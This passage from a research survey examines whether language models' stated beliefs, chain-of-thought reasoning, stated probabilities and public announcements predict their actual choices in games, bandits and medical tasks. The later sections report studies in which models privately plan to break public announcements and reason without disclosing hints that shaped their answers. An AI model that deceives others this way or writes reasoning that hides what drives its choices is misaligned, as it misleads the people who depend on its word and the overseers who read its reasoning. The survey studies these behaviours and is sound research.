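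Liar's Dice, one of the five games, ends in a win or a loss, so risk aversion can't explain a mismatch between a model's stated belief and its move. In the best-scoring runs, the moves fitted the stated belief only 42 to 47% of the time. Random moves fitted it 12% of the time, so the beliefs clearly carried information about the moves.

Differences between the two prompts may explain some of these mismatches. The belief prompt described an opponent with no exploitable weaknesses, while the move prompt didn't describe the opponent. A model could therefore have imagined different opponents in the two calls. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to repeat the test with matching prompts.

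Beliefs that models express in words are even harder to score. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) converts phrases about likelihood into weights before calculating the best response, so a mismatch between that response and the model's choice could also come from converting "probably" into the wrong number.

### A test that allows for any attitude to risk

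Researchers can test a model's stated belief without knowing how the model values the outcomes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did so with medical diagnoses in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 100 of them. A cautious model might diagnose more patients than a bold one. But if the 30% includes everything the model has inferred about the disease, it should be equally common among the diagnosed and undiagnosed patients. If 40% of the diagnosed patients and 20% of the others have the disease, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

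Yamin and colleagues ran this test on GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, with four medical tasks each. All 16 combinations of model and task failed. The failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of 5 to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 15% for Llama.

A second test was whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly violated this pattern in only one. For the stronger models, then, stated beliefs were a useful but incomplete guide to decisions.

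The method assumes that the model values the outcomes the same way for every patient. A model that took more care with older patients could fail even if it reported its beliefs honestly. Poker would suit the first test well, because the cards show whether the opponent was bluffing. Among hands where a model reports the same chance that its opponent is bluffing, the ones it calls shouldn't turn out to be bluffs more often than the ones it folds.

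### The knowing–doing gap in bandit tasks

Dai and colleagues looked for a "knowing–doing gap" in poker. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had already measured one in a simpler setting, the multi-armed bandit. They credit the idea to Paglieri and colleagues (2024) and Ruoss and colleagues (2024). A multi-armed bandit is like a row of slot machines (the "arms") with unknown average payoffs. A player has to balance using the arm that has paid best so far against trying others that might pay more.

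One good solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average reward. In a common version, the score of arm *a* after *t* plays is

$$\bar r_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}}$$

where *r̄ₐ* is its average reward and *Nₐ* is how often the player has tried it. After 20 plays, an arm that has averaged 0.5 over ten tries scores 1.27, while one that has averaged 0.3 over two tries scores 2.03. The player should choose the second. Arms that it has never tried come before both.

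The researchers told Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations pointed to the right arm 87% of the time. In those cases, they report, it chose that arm 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the arms it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the second figure. If the 21% is a share of all decisions, the model followed its correct calculations 24% of the time.)

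So the model typically failed by going back to a familiar arm when the rule selected an untried one. Like Claude Haiku 4.5's departure from the poker rule, this shows a failure to follow an instruction, because the prompt told the model to act on the scores and left no role for its own attitude to risk. The failure could be mistaken for risk aversion, since an untried arm has the most uncertain payoff.

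The failure also seems fairly narrow. When the researchers had every arm tried once at the start, so that Gemma 2 27B had some information about each, it performed nearly as well as the UCB rule.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train smaller Gemma models, rewarding reasoning that led to high payoffs. With ten arms, training raised the share of arms the 2-billion-parameter model tried by 12 percentage points, and both trained models lost less reward relative to the best arm. A bonus for trying new arms raised the share tried from 50% to 70%. They conclude that training narrows the knowing–doing gap, but their main results cover exploration and payoffs and include no new measurement of how often a correct calculation led to the matching action.

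*PaperGuide* (2026) reports how often Qwen2.5-7B's choices matched its reasoning before and after it was trained to read scientific papers. Before training, the model reasoned correctly in 13.7% of steps and then chose the matching arm 41.6% of the time. After training, the figures were 16.5% and 50.3%. A random choice among the three arms would match 33% of the time, so the original model did only slightly better than chance.

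*Agentic Large Language Models* lists three possible reasons for such gaps: the model lacks the ability, it has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted, or it has the relevant information but doesn't connect it to its choice of action. To support the second, the survey cites work by Akata and colleagues, in which extra prompting helped models use their predictions about other players. The matrix games complicate this explanation, because writing a belief into the prompt changed the models' moves without reliably improving them.

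### Does the reasoning cause the choice?

These studies all compare what a model writes with what it does. To test whether the writing causes the choice, researchers at first changed the prompt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with cues that pushed them towards particular answers. The models justified those answers without mentioning the cues, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

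*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) altered models' stated reasoning to test whether their answers depended on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes such tests on Claude models, which cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after the cut, the model didn't need the missing part. If an inserted mistake leads to a wrong answer, the reasoning had some influence on the answer.

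These experiments test different properties of reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and necessary if changing it would change the answer. Reasoning that leaves out an influential cue is incomplete but may still be necessary. An observer who only wants to predict the choice needs the reasoning to be sufficient, but not complete or necessary.

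Models trained to reason at length before answering still give far from complete accounts of their reasoning. When they used a hint in tests by Chen and colleagues (2025), they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Chua and Evans (2025) found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but according to *Lie to Me*, Chua and Evans tested only hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

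Other researchers have tried to decode a model's final answer from its activations before it starts to reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that this often worked in models that weren't specially trained to reason. In the one reasoning model tested, decoding had some success, but attempts to change the answer by steering mostly failed. The paper notes that an early answer can be sensible, because a model that is already confident gains little from working everything out again and may do better to return to its first answer if it makes a mistake halfway.

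Settling on an answer before reasoning is more harmful when that answer is wrong. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes cases in one open-weight model where the reasoning was often sound and mentioned the decisive fact, but did not change the answer the model had already chosen.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point in a reasoning trace where the answer becomes fixed. Before that point, models often considered other answers with high confidence, so the early reasoning seems to have mattered. Later steps appeared to have no influence on the final answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into the reasoning and finds that its causal role depends on how difficult the task is.

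Even when a model's reasoning and its direct answers activate the same internal concepts, the answer may not depend much on those concepts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, identified such shared concepts, then removed them to see how far the probability of the answer fell. Overlap did not reliably predict the size of the drop.

### Watching a decision form

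In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed single decisions from start to finish. They gave the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b a text map of a 9 × 9 grid, where it had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, it reasoned and then moved left, right, up or down.

The researchers stopped the model's reasoning at many points, forced an immediate choice among the four moves, and recorded the probability of each. The move that the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning trace and 0.92 over the last quarter. The researchers defined commitment as the point after which the most probable move never changed. The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the trace.

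In 753 of the 1,276 decisions, the researchers found a sentence in which the model committed to a move. In all but one of these, the forced choice had already settled, a median of 523 tokens earlier. Someone reading the trace would therefore have learned the decision later than someone who forced an early answer.

The model's top move changed six times on average before settling. Some of these changes may mean little, since a tiny shift can reorder moves that are almost equally likely. The changes also had little to do with what the model reported about the grid. Okcu and colleagues asked it about features such as nearby walls, and the correctness of its answers changed in only 14 of the 682 cases where the top move changed. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but moved into it anyway.

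To test whether the reasoning text affected the choice, the researchers combined the map from one decision with the opening of the reasoning from another. The model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the added reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on that map. The added text probably described a different position on the grid, so the model may have followed false information about where it was rather than an argument for a particular move.

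Even a tenth of a borrowed trace had this effect, which is odd, because the model was usually still undecided after the first tenth of its own trace. The decisions in this test may not have been typical.

In another experiment, Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence stating that the second most likely move was correct. When the model's eventual move still had a probability below 0.7, the top choice always switched to the suggested move. At probabilities of 0.95 or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the top choice in only 9.6% of cases.

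Changing the activations had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction did. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in at most 20.8% of cases. Other edits to the activations might work better.

### Settled but still reversible

A model can commit to a choice early in its reasoning and still change it in response to a sentence inserted later, so the two results are compatible. Suppose the forced choice is "left" from the halfway point of the trace onwards. Deleting the second half would leave the choice unchanged, so that half wasn't necessary. But the sentences the model happened to write there may simply have kept supporting "left", and a sentence in favour of "up" could still have changed the outcome.

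Because the inserted sentences state which move is correct, their effect shows that the model responds to text in its trace, but not that its own arguments had persuaded it. The same applies to the borrowed reasoning if it worked by misdescribing the map. To isolate the effect of the argument, an experimenter would have to keep the facts in the trace correct and change only the step from those facts to the move.

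The first half of the trace may also influence the choice. The model usually began without a clear preference and developed one as it reasoned, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it picked a move at the start and spent the whole trace justifying it.

### From a grid to a card table

The grid lacks most of what makes strategic games difficult. The model could see the whole map and had no opponent to form beliefs about, and every move had a certain result, so there were no risks to weigh. The results also come from one fairly small model on one layout. Since the role of reasoning varies with difficulty, a model could commit to a decision much earlier or later in a harder game.

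Commitment may need a different definition in poker. A player following a mixed strategy might settle early on calling 60% of the time and folding 40%, and keep to those odds until it acts. The forced choice would then show no rise towards certainty, even though the strategy was already fixed. Researchers would have to look for the point where the probabilities stop changing, rather than the point where one action becomes nearly certain.

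The techniques should carry over to any open-weight model that plays poker. A researcher could make the model choose an action before it writes its estimate of equity and again afterwards. If the model prefers calling just as strongly before writing the estimate as after, the estimate probably didn't produce that preference. The researcher could then raise the written estimate without changing the cards and see whether the model bets more.

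## Stated probabilities and the moves actually sampled

Mixed strategies make sense in games where opponents can punish predictable moves. In poker, a player who never bluffs wins little with strong cards because opponents learn to fold, and one who bluffs with every weak hand soon gets called. A plan to bluff at random avoids both problems only if the player's choices are actually random.

### An uneven game of rock-paper-scissors

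Suppose that paper's win over rock takes only 2/9 of a point from the loser, while the other two wins take a full point. If a player picks rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, the opponent's average payoff from each move is

$$\text{rock: } s-\tfrac{2}{9}p,\qquad \text{paper: } \tfrac{2}{9}r-s,\qquad \text{scissors: } p-r$$

If any of these were positive, the opponent could profit by repeating that move. To prevent this, the player makes all three zero, which requires *r* = *p* and *s* = (2/9)*p*. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the player should choose rock 45% of the time, paper 45% and scissors 10%. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

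A player who states this mix but always plays rock, one of its two most likely moves, would lose about 22 points over 100 games to an opponent who notices and plays paper. A player who always plays paper would lose 100. Even a player who tosses a fair coin between rock and paper, leaving out only scissors, would lose about 11.

But against an opponent who always plays the equilibrium strategy, all of these players break even on average, so their scores alone wouldn't show that they had departed from the stated mix.

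### How many plays a test needs

A single game is weak evidence of whether a player follows its stated probabilities. A player who always plays rock is only about twice as likely to play it in one game as a player who plays it 45% of the time. Ten rocks in a row would be much stronger evidence, because a player who really played rock 45% of the time would produce them only about once in 3,000 tries. One move can refute the stated probabilities only if the player had said it would never make that move.

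With more plays, a researcher can compare the stated probability with the action distribution. If a player chooses a move with probability *p* in each of *n* independent plays, the observed share has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}}=0.05$$

for a 50-50 mix and 100 plays. An honest 50-50 player will therefore usually choose each move between 40 and 60 times, and halving the error takes 400 plays. Rare moves are harder to check. A player who really chooses scissors 10% of the time will go 29 games without it about 5% of the time.

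The formula assumes the plays are independent. A player who strictly alternates heads and tails gets exactly 50 heads in 100, which is closer to the target than a fair coin usually gets, but an opponent could predict every move. Averaging over different prompts can also mislead. A model that always picks the first option listed will appear to mix 50-50 if the researcher swaps the order half the time.

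### Stating the mix, then playing a favourite

*Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024) tested Mistral v0.3, a small open-weight model, on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The model correctly stated that each player should choose heads half the time, but it chose heads in 77.9% of 1,000 plays. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the equilibrium, the figure rose to 81.6%.

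Mistral could write code that chose heads or tails with equal probability, but it also wrote equal-probability code for altered games, where that was wrong. For example, the correct strategy in the uneven game above, where paper's win over rock is worth 2 points, is to play scissors half the time. So Mistral didn't carry out a mix it could code correctly, and it separately failed to work out the right mix for unfamiliar games.

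More capable models sometimes solved the second problem but still had the first. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. With a target of 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls, more than eight standard errors below the target. All eight models almost always answered "0" when the target was just below 50% and "1" when it was just above. Raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum made practically no difference.

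Preferences for particular words affected choices only when the target probabilities were exactly equal. Gemini chose "sun" about 98% of the time when told to choose between "sun" and "moon" with equal probability. It never chose "sun" when that word came first and had a target probability of 49%.

In another task, five models had to assign a fragment of genetic material that matched two genes equally well. Of the earlier fragments, 1,000 had gone to the first gene and 1,500 to the second, and the final counts were supposed to match the true proportions. The models calculated that they should pick the first gene 40% of the time, but they almost never picked it.

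If the models had followed their stated probabilities, an observer's best guess would have been right 60% of the time. Instead, they chose the gene with the higher stated probability nearly every time, so the stated probabilities were inaccurate but still showed which choice to expect.

The pattern was less consistent in games. In a version of matching pennies where the correct mix was heads 40% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 again responded in steps as the researchers varied the payoffs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 followed neither a step pattern nor the correct mix. When Yang and Zhang presented a similar game as a start-up choosing between luxury and affordable products, models were less likely to look for a mix. They tended to reason about what the rival would expect, then what the rival would expect them to expect, and settle on one product.

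### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

Language models generate text partly at random, but the scores they give to possible answers can be too far apart for sampling to produce the intended mix. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that for some target mixes, GPT-4o's score for the top answer was more than 14 higher than its score for the next. By the formula that Buchanan and Foster applied to portfolio choices, a gap of 14 still gives odds of about 1,100 to 1 at a temperature of 2, the highest setting available. Producing a 70-30 mix from that gap would take a temperature of nearly 17.

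When the target distribution was 70-30, GPT-4o gave the more likely answer in all 200 calls, yet it described the distribution correctly when asked. This comparison favors the description a bit, since the prompt had just supplied the numbers. A test on opinion surveys is more convincing because the model had to supply the distribution itself. Its direct estimates of how Americans had answered were off by 22% of the probability on average, compared with 46% when it answered as 100 imagined respondents, one at a time.

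Training to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues tracked the open model OLMo-2 through its training and found that the average error grew from 0.24 before instruction training to 0.44 at the end, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Qwen2.5 got no worse after further training on code without instructions. The versions without instruction training weren't reliable either, so instruction training amplified an existing weakness.

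The weakness extends beyond coin flips. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) has 448 problems that call for random samples, including lists to shuffle and programs with random outputs. No model produced a plausible set of 100 samples on more than 40% of them. GPT-5.4 did so on about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 5%.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) showed that an opponent could exploit a model's failure to randomize. Gemini models were told to inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't exploit the choice. If the models had chosen uniformly at random, an attacker would have succeeded 75% of the time. An attacker who picked the server that the model inspected least would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

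### Randomness from a string of characters

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, propose a remedy that needs no outside tool. They prompt the model to write a random string and then use it to make the choice. Models often did this by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking the remainder after dividing by some number.

In the uneven game above, a model could divide the sum of the character codes by 20 and play rock for remainders 0 to 8, paper for 9 to 17 and scissors for 18 or 19. If the sum were 1,357, the remainder would be 17 and the model would play paper. The choice then depends on many slightly random characters instead of one word that the model strongly favours.

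The method brought the action distribution closer to the target in 24 of 25 combinations of five models and five tasks. For a coin that should land heads 30% of the time, GPT-4o's error without the method was equal to that of a player who always answers "tails", and the method removed 92% of it. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B came close to a computer's random number generator.

Misaki and Akiba also tested the method at ordinary rock-paper-scissors against ten strong bots that look for patterns. In each match of 100 games, the bots could see every earlier move and the model couldn't. Models that chose freely lost consistently, and an instruction to choose randomly helped only partly. With the string, the average score was close to zero. That is a good result, because random play guarantees an average of zero against any opponent and can't do better. (Luck alone would typically move the score of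 a single match by about eight points.)

With this remedy, models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong, and a model that uses only the first character of a string will reproduce whatever bias that character has. Still, the results show that a model which always gives the most likely answer may be able to mix if it chooses by a different method. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that frontier models can also hit low target probabilities.

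### Newer models and a random number tool

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether newer models had overcome the problem. The study separates choosing the right mix from carrying it out. In one task, the prompt gave the model the probabilities and it only had to follow them. In the other, the model played a version of matching pennies and had to choose the probabilities itself.

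Foster raised one prize in the game from two to eight times the base amount. The player who could win this prize should still choose each action half the time, because that mix leaves the opponent with no better option and the opponent's prizes hadn't changed. The opponent should respond by reducing how often they choose the action that makes the big prize possible, to only one game out of eight.

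When they reasoned before answering, all six models instead favored the action that could win the large prize. When that prize was at its highest value, they chose this action in 95 to 99.7% of replies. In the experiment by Goeree and Holt that Foster adapted, 96% of people also chose it, so people make this error too.

Foster also read a sample of the models' reasoning. In all 16 replies from Gemma 4, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. In one, it wrote that it should be flipping a coin but added, "But since I have to pick one," and chose the big prize. An observer should therefore rely on the final conclusion in such a reply and ignore the mix worked out earlier.

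The model's position is defensible in a one-shot game against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, because both actions then earn the same on average. Picking one action becomes a mistake when an opponent can anticipate the choice, for instance after watching other copies of the same model.

That defence doesn't apply to the task with given probabilities, where the models were simply told to follow them. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the more likely action every time the two probabilities differed, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Reasoning before answering increased the error for some models, and doubled Qwen3.8's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points.

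Foster then gave the models an optional tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between how often each model should have chosen an action and how often it did.

| Model | Given probabilities, no tool | Given probabilities, tool available | Game, tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
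| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 |

Because the samples are finite, even a player who followed the given probabilities perfectly would show a gap of about 2.5 points in the first three rows and 1.3 in the last three, where Foster collected more replies. With the tool, all six models therefore followed a given mix about as closely as possible, but in the game most of them still didn't play the right mix.

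Showing the models their own earlier choices was a poor substitute for the tool. With a 50-50 target, five of the six models came close to the right share, but they did so by switching actions 80 to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-move sequences contained exactly five of each action, whereas a fair coin would split evenly in about 12 of 48. Gemma would therefore look like an excellent randomiser if only the share of each action were measured.

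### How little models randomise in poker

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models each play 5,000 hands of two-player poker against GTO Wizard AI, a program that closely approximates equilibrium play. They also charted what two of the models did with each starting hand and compared this with the program's choices.

The models mixed far less than the program did. GPT-5.3, for example, raised an opening bet only with the very best hands and called with almost everything else, so an opponent who sees it raise can guess its cards. Provost and colleagues think the models mix so little because they look for the best move for the hand they hold, without considering the other hands they might have had.

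The charts are too coarse to measure the mixing precisely. A particular suited hand, such as an ace and a five, would come up in a given seat only seven or eight times in 5,000 hands. A model that raised it 90% of the time could easily appear to raise it always. But an even split would rarely look so uniform, so the lack of mixing across many hands probably isn't due to chance.

The benchmark's win rates don't measure this weakness because GTO Wizard AI, the program the models play against, doesn't adapt to its opponents. Like the equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors, it gains when an opponent makes moves that are bad in themselves, but not when an opponent plays good moves at the wrong frequencies. The best model, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16 big blinds per hundred hands, while a player who always folded would lose about 65. According to *PokerSkill* (2026), GPT-5.5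 lost 13.2 big blinds per hundred hands by default and only 5.7 with an added framework of poker skills, but neither figure shows whether it had become harder to predict.

Singla and colleagues tried to measure mixing, or randomising between actions, in their poker tournaments. They grouped decisions by betting round and seat, then scored each group as 1 minus the share of the most common action. They put the typical score for equilibrium play at 0.35 to 0.55. But each group contains many different hands, so a player who always raises the best 40% of hands and always folds the rest would score 0.40 without randomising. A better test would repeat the identical hand, with the same bets, in many separate sessions.

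### Insincerity, self-knowledge or a limit on randomising

A model that states one mix of moves and plays another could be insincere, with no intention of following the stated mix. It could lack self-knowledge and wrongly expect its choices to vary. Or it could intend to mix but be unable to choose at random without a tool. These explanations imply different behavior when the model has access to a random number tool.

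When the prompt supplied the probabilities in Foster's tests, the three commercial models used the tool to draw a number in every decision. They then chose the less likely action 168 to 179 times out of 960, where perfect play would average 166. This is strong evidence against insincerity, because an insincere player would have little reason to use the tool and would override any number that pointed to a move it didn't want. The results are less informative about a strategy that a model proposes for itself.

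The models used the optional tool almost every time they had probabilities to follow, whereas a model with poor self-knowledge would be expected to see no need for it. This is only weak evidence of self-knowledge, because mentioning a tool is itself a hint to use it. A direct test would ask a model, without mentioning a tool, how often it will choose each action in 100 new sessions. Many models would probably repeat the target they had been given, since models predicted their own rates of behaviour poorly in Blandfort and Pawar's study.

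If the problem is a limit on randomising, giving the model a source of randomness should fix it without any other change, and it does. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters could also turn a random number in the prompt into a correct sample. This explanation fits the evidence best, but the limit seems to apply mainly to choosing at random directly in the answer, since the string method gets several models to supply the randomness themselves.

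A tool can fail even when a model uses it sensibly. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code, the code was reasonable, but the results hardly varied, probably because the software restarted its random number generator from the same point each time. An observer who saw only the moves might have attributed the lack of variation to the model.

None of the three explanations accounts for Gemma 4's behavior in the matching game. It used the tool in 98% of decisions when the prizes were balanced, but in only 7% when one prize was larger. It could have mixed, and the prompt hadn't asked it to, so it seems to have chosen not to. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) separates the choice of whether to mix from the ability to produce randomness by supplying the random choices itself.

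Even when the models could use a tool to draw random numbers, an opponent who had studied a sample of their earlier choices could have earned an estimated 4 to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against Gemma 4, Gemini, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron. Foster found no clear gain against Haiku or Luna, which used the tool in most of their decisions. Knowing whether a model has drawn a random number may be more useful for predicting its next move than knowing the probabilities it stated.

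## Announced intentions and later actions

In poker, models almost always carried out the decision they had just written down, but their opponents did not read that decision. An announcement goes to the other players, who may act on it, so the speaker has a reason to lie. A model that intends to break its word can still record that intention accurately in private. An observer who can read the private record may therefore predict the model's move better than one who sees only the announcement.

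### Talk that costs nothing

Economists use the term cheap talk for announcements that neither bind the player who makes them nor reduce that player's earnings. Cheap talk can still be informative when the players want the same outcome. In the game Weakest Link, five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5. Each earns three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice their own. If everyone chooses 5, everyone earns 5. A player who expects the others to choose 5 does best to match them, since an effort of 4 would earn only 4. The announcement "I will choose 5" is therefore believable, because if the others believe it and choose 5 too, the player who made it does best by following through.

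In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 to the person who eats it and costs 2, and an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. Switching to the expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment and adds 6/5 = 1.20 to their share of the bill, so they gain 3.80 whatever the others order. If all five switch, each ends up with 10 − 8 = 2, compared with 5 − 2 = 3 if all had ordered the cheap dish. Each diner would like the others to order cheaply, and so has a reason to announce "cheap" and then order the expensive dish.

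Suppose a diner privately writes "announce cheap, order expensive" and then does both. A researcher who reads the note can predict the order, even though the announcement is false. The other diners hear only the announcement, which will mislead them unless they have worked out the incentives.

### Announcements the models did not make

In April 2026, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games that each lasted one round. Besides the two above, there were four others:

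- In El Farol Bar, going to the bar pays 10 if fewer than half the players go and loses 5 otherwise. Staying home pays nothing.
- In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer earns 0. A player who doesn't volunteer earns 1 if somebody else does and loses 5 if nobody does.
- In the Tragedy of the Commons, each player catches up to five fish, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds three per player.
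- In Public Goods, players put up to five tokens each into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally.

The researchers assigned each model an announcement instead of having it write its own. The prompt stated what the model had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then asked for its actual move. This let the researchers give every model the same situations. In 56.6% of them, the model's move differed from its assigned announcement.

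The scenario counts imply that each model received every possible announcement equally often. A player that ignored its announcement would therefore break it half the time in the three games with two actions and five times out of six in the three games with six actions, for an average of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini matched this baseline, breaking 50% of its announcements in each two-action game and 83% in each six-action game, so it behaved as if the announcements weren't there. The average for all nine models is below the baseline, which suggests that the announcements influenced the models' choices somewhat. Qwen3-30B kept about 70% of its announcements.

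The models' explanations fit this reading. A judge model, GPT-5.1, scored the explanations for 20,428 broken announcements for signs that the model was aware of breaking its word. About half didn't mention the announcement at all. The share was 83% for GPT-5-mini and 19% for Qwen3-235B. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the promise-breaking is unreflective pursuit of points, not deliberate deception. But the prompt asked for "brief reasoning", so leaving out the announcement is weak evidence that a model had overlooked it. If the announcement wasn't a promise, the model also had little reason to discuss breaking it.

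In one of the printed examples, Qwen3-30B was assigned an announcement of 0 fish and wrote that it should keep its commitment and that 0 was optimal, but the recorded action is 5. Either the model's answer contradicted its reasoning or the record is wrong.

In El Farol Bar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of its assigned announcement in 23 of 24 scenarios, so an observer could have predicted almost all its moves by reversing the announcements. The reversals don't look like clever deception, because 11 of the 23 would have lost it points if the other players had done what they announced.

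### Plan, announcement, action

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), the follow-up, let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five copies of one model (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick) played the same six games for ten rounds each. In each round, every player first wrote a private plan with its intended action, what it would announce and how it might react to the others. The players then made their announcements one after another, each seeing the earlier ones, and chose their actions after seeing all five. After the round, they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each other. Each model played each game in 20 groups, which gives 1,000 decisions per model and game.

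The researchers compared the three stages. A player breaks its commitment if its action differs from its announcement. The premeditation rate is the share of broken commitments in which the announcement had already differed from the private plan:

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\#\{\text{action}\neq\text{announcement and announcement}\neq\text{plan}\}}{\#\{\text{action}\neq\text{announcement}\}}$$

Suppose a player makes 20 decisions in a game with two actions. In 8 of them, the plan, announcement and action all agree. In 2, the player plans to lie but then does what it announced. In 1, it announces its plan honestly and then changes its mind. In the other 9, it announces something other than its plan and then follows the plan. The player has broken 10 of its 20 announcements, and it planned to break 9 of those 10, so its premeditation rate is 90%. Predicting its actions from its plans would have been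 right in 8 + 9 = 17 cases (85%), compared with 8 + 2 = 10 cases (50%) using its announcements.

(With six actions the rate is less clear-cut, because the final action can differ from both the plan and the announcement. The paper's text excludes such cases from premeditation, but its formula includes them.)

### How often the models broke their word

The first figure in each cell is the share of announcements that the model broke, and the figure in brackets is the premeditation rate.

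| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Public Goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% (76%) | 0% (none broken) | 25.0% (75%) |

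Each model's honesty varies widely between games. GPT-5.2 ranges from 15.3% to 96.7%, Claude from 0% to 61.9% and Llama from 10.1% to 98.6%. (The paper's conclusion gives a range of 0 to 98.6% "for the same model", but the 0 is Claude's and the 98.6% is Llama's.) Llama's reliability in the Tragedy of the Commons would not have predicted its behavior in El Farol Bar, where it went against nearly every announcement it made.

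Claude's perfect record in Weakest Link is what cheap talk theory would predict, since honesty is in everyone's interest in that game. All of Claude's groups earned the maximum of 5 in every round.

In seven of the 17 combinations of model and game with any broken announcements, more than 90% of the deviations were premeditated. Shi and colleagues single out GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma as the exception, at 4.5%, but the rate was also below half in three other combinations: GPT-5.2 in El Farol Bar, Llama in the Tragedy of the Commons and Claude in the Volunteer's Dilemma. The claim that deviations are "predominantly" planned is true of the pooled data, at about 79%, but not of every combination.

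### The same broken promises, opposite dinners

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama broke their announcements about equally often, and nearly all of these breaks were planned in advance. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, while Llama did the reverse. The GPT-5.2 players earned 2.00 each in every round, and the Llama players averaged 2.99, close to the most the group could earn.

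Llama's behaviour hardly seems deceptive. A diner who says "expensive" and then orders cheaply gives up 3.80, and the diners it supposedly deceived benefit. This has no obvious strategic purpose, and the study doesn't explain it. If we counted only broken promises, these players would look nearly identical to GPT-5.2's.

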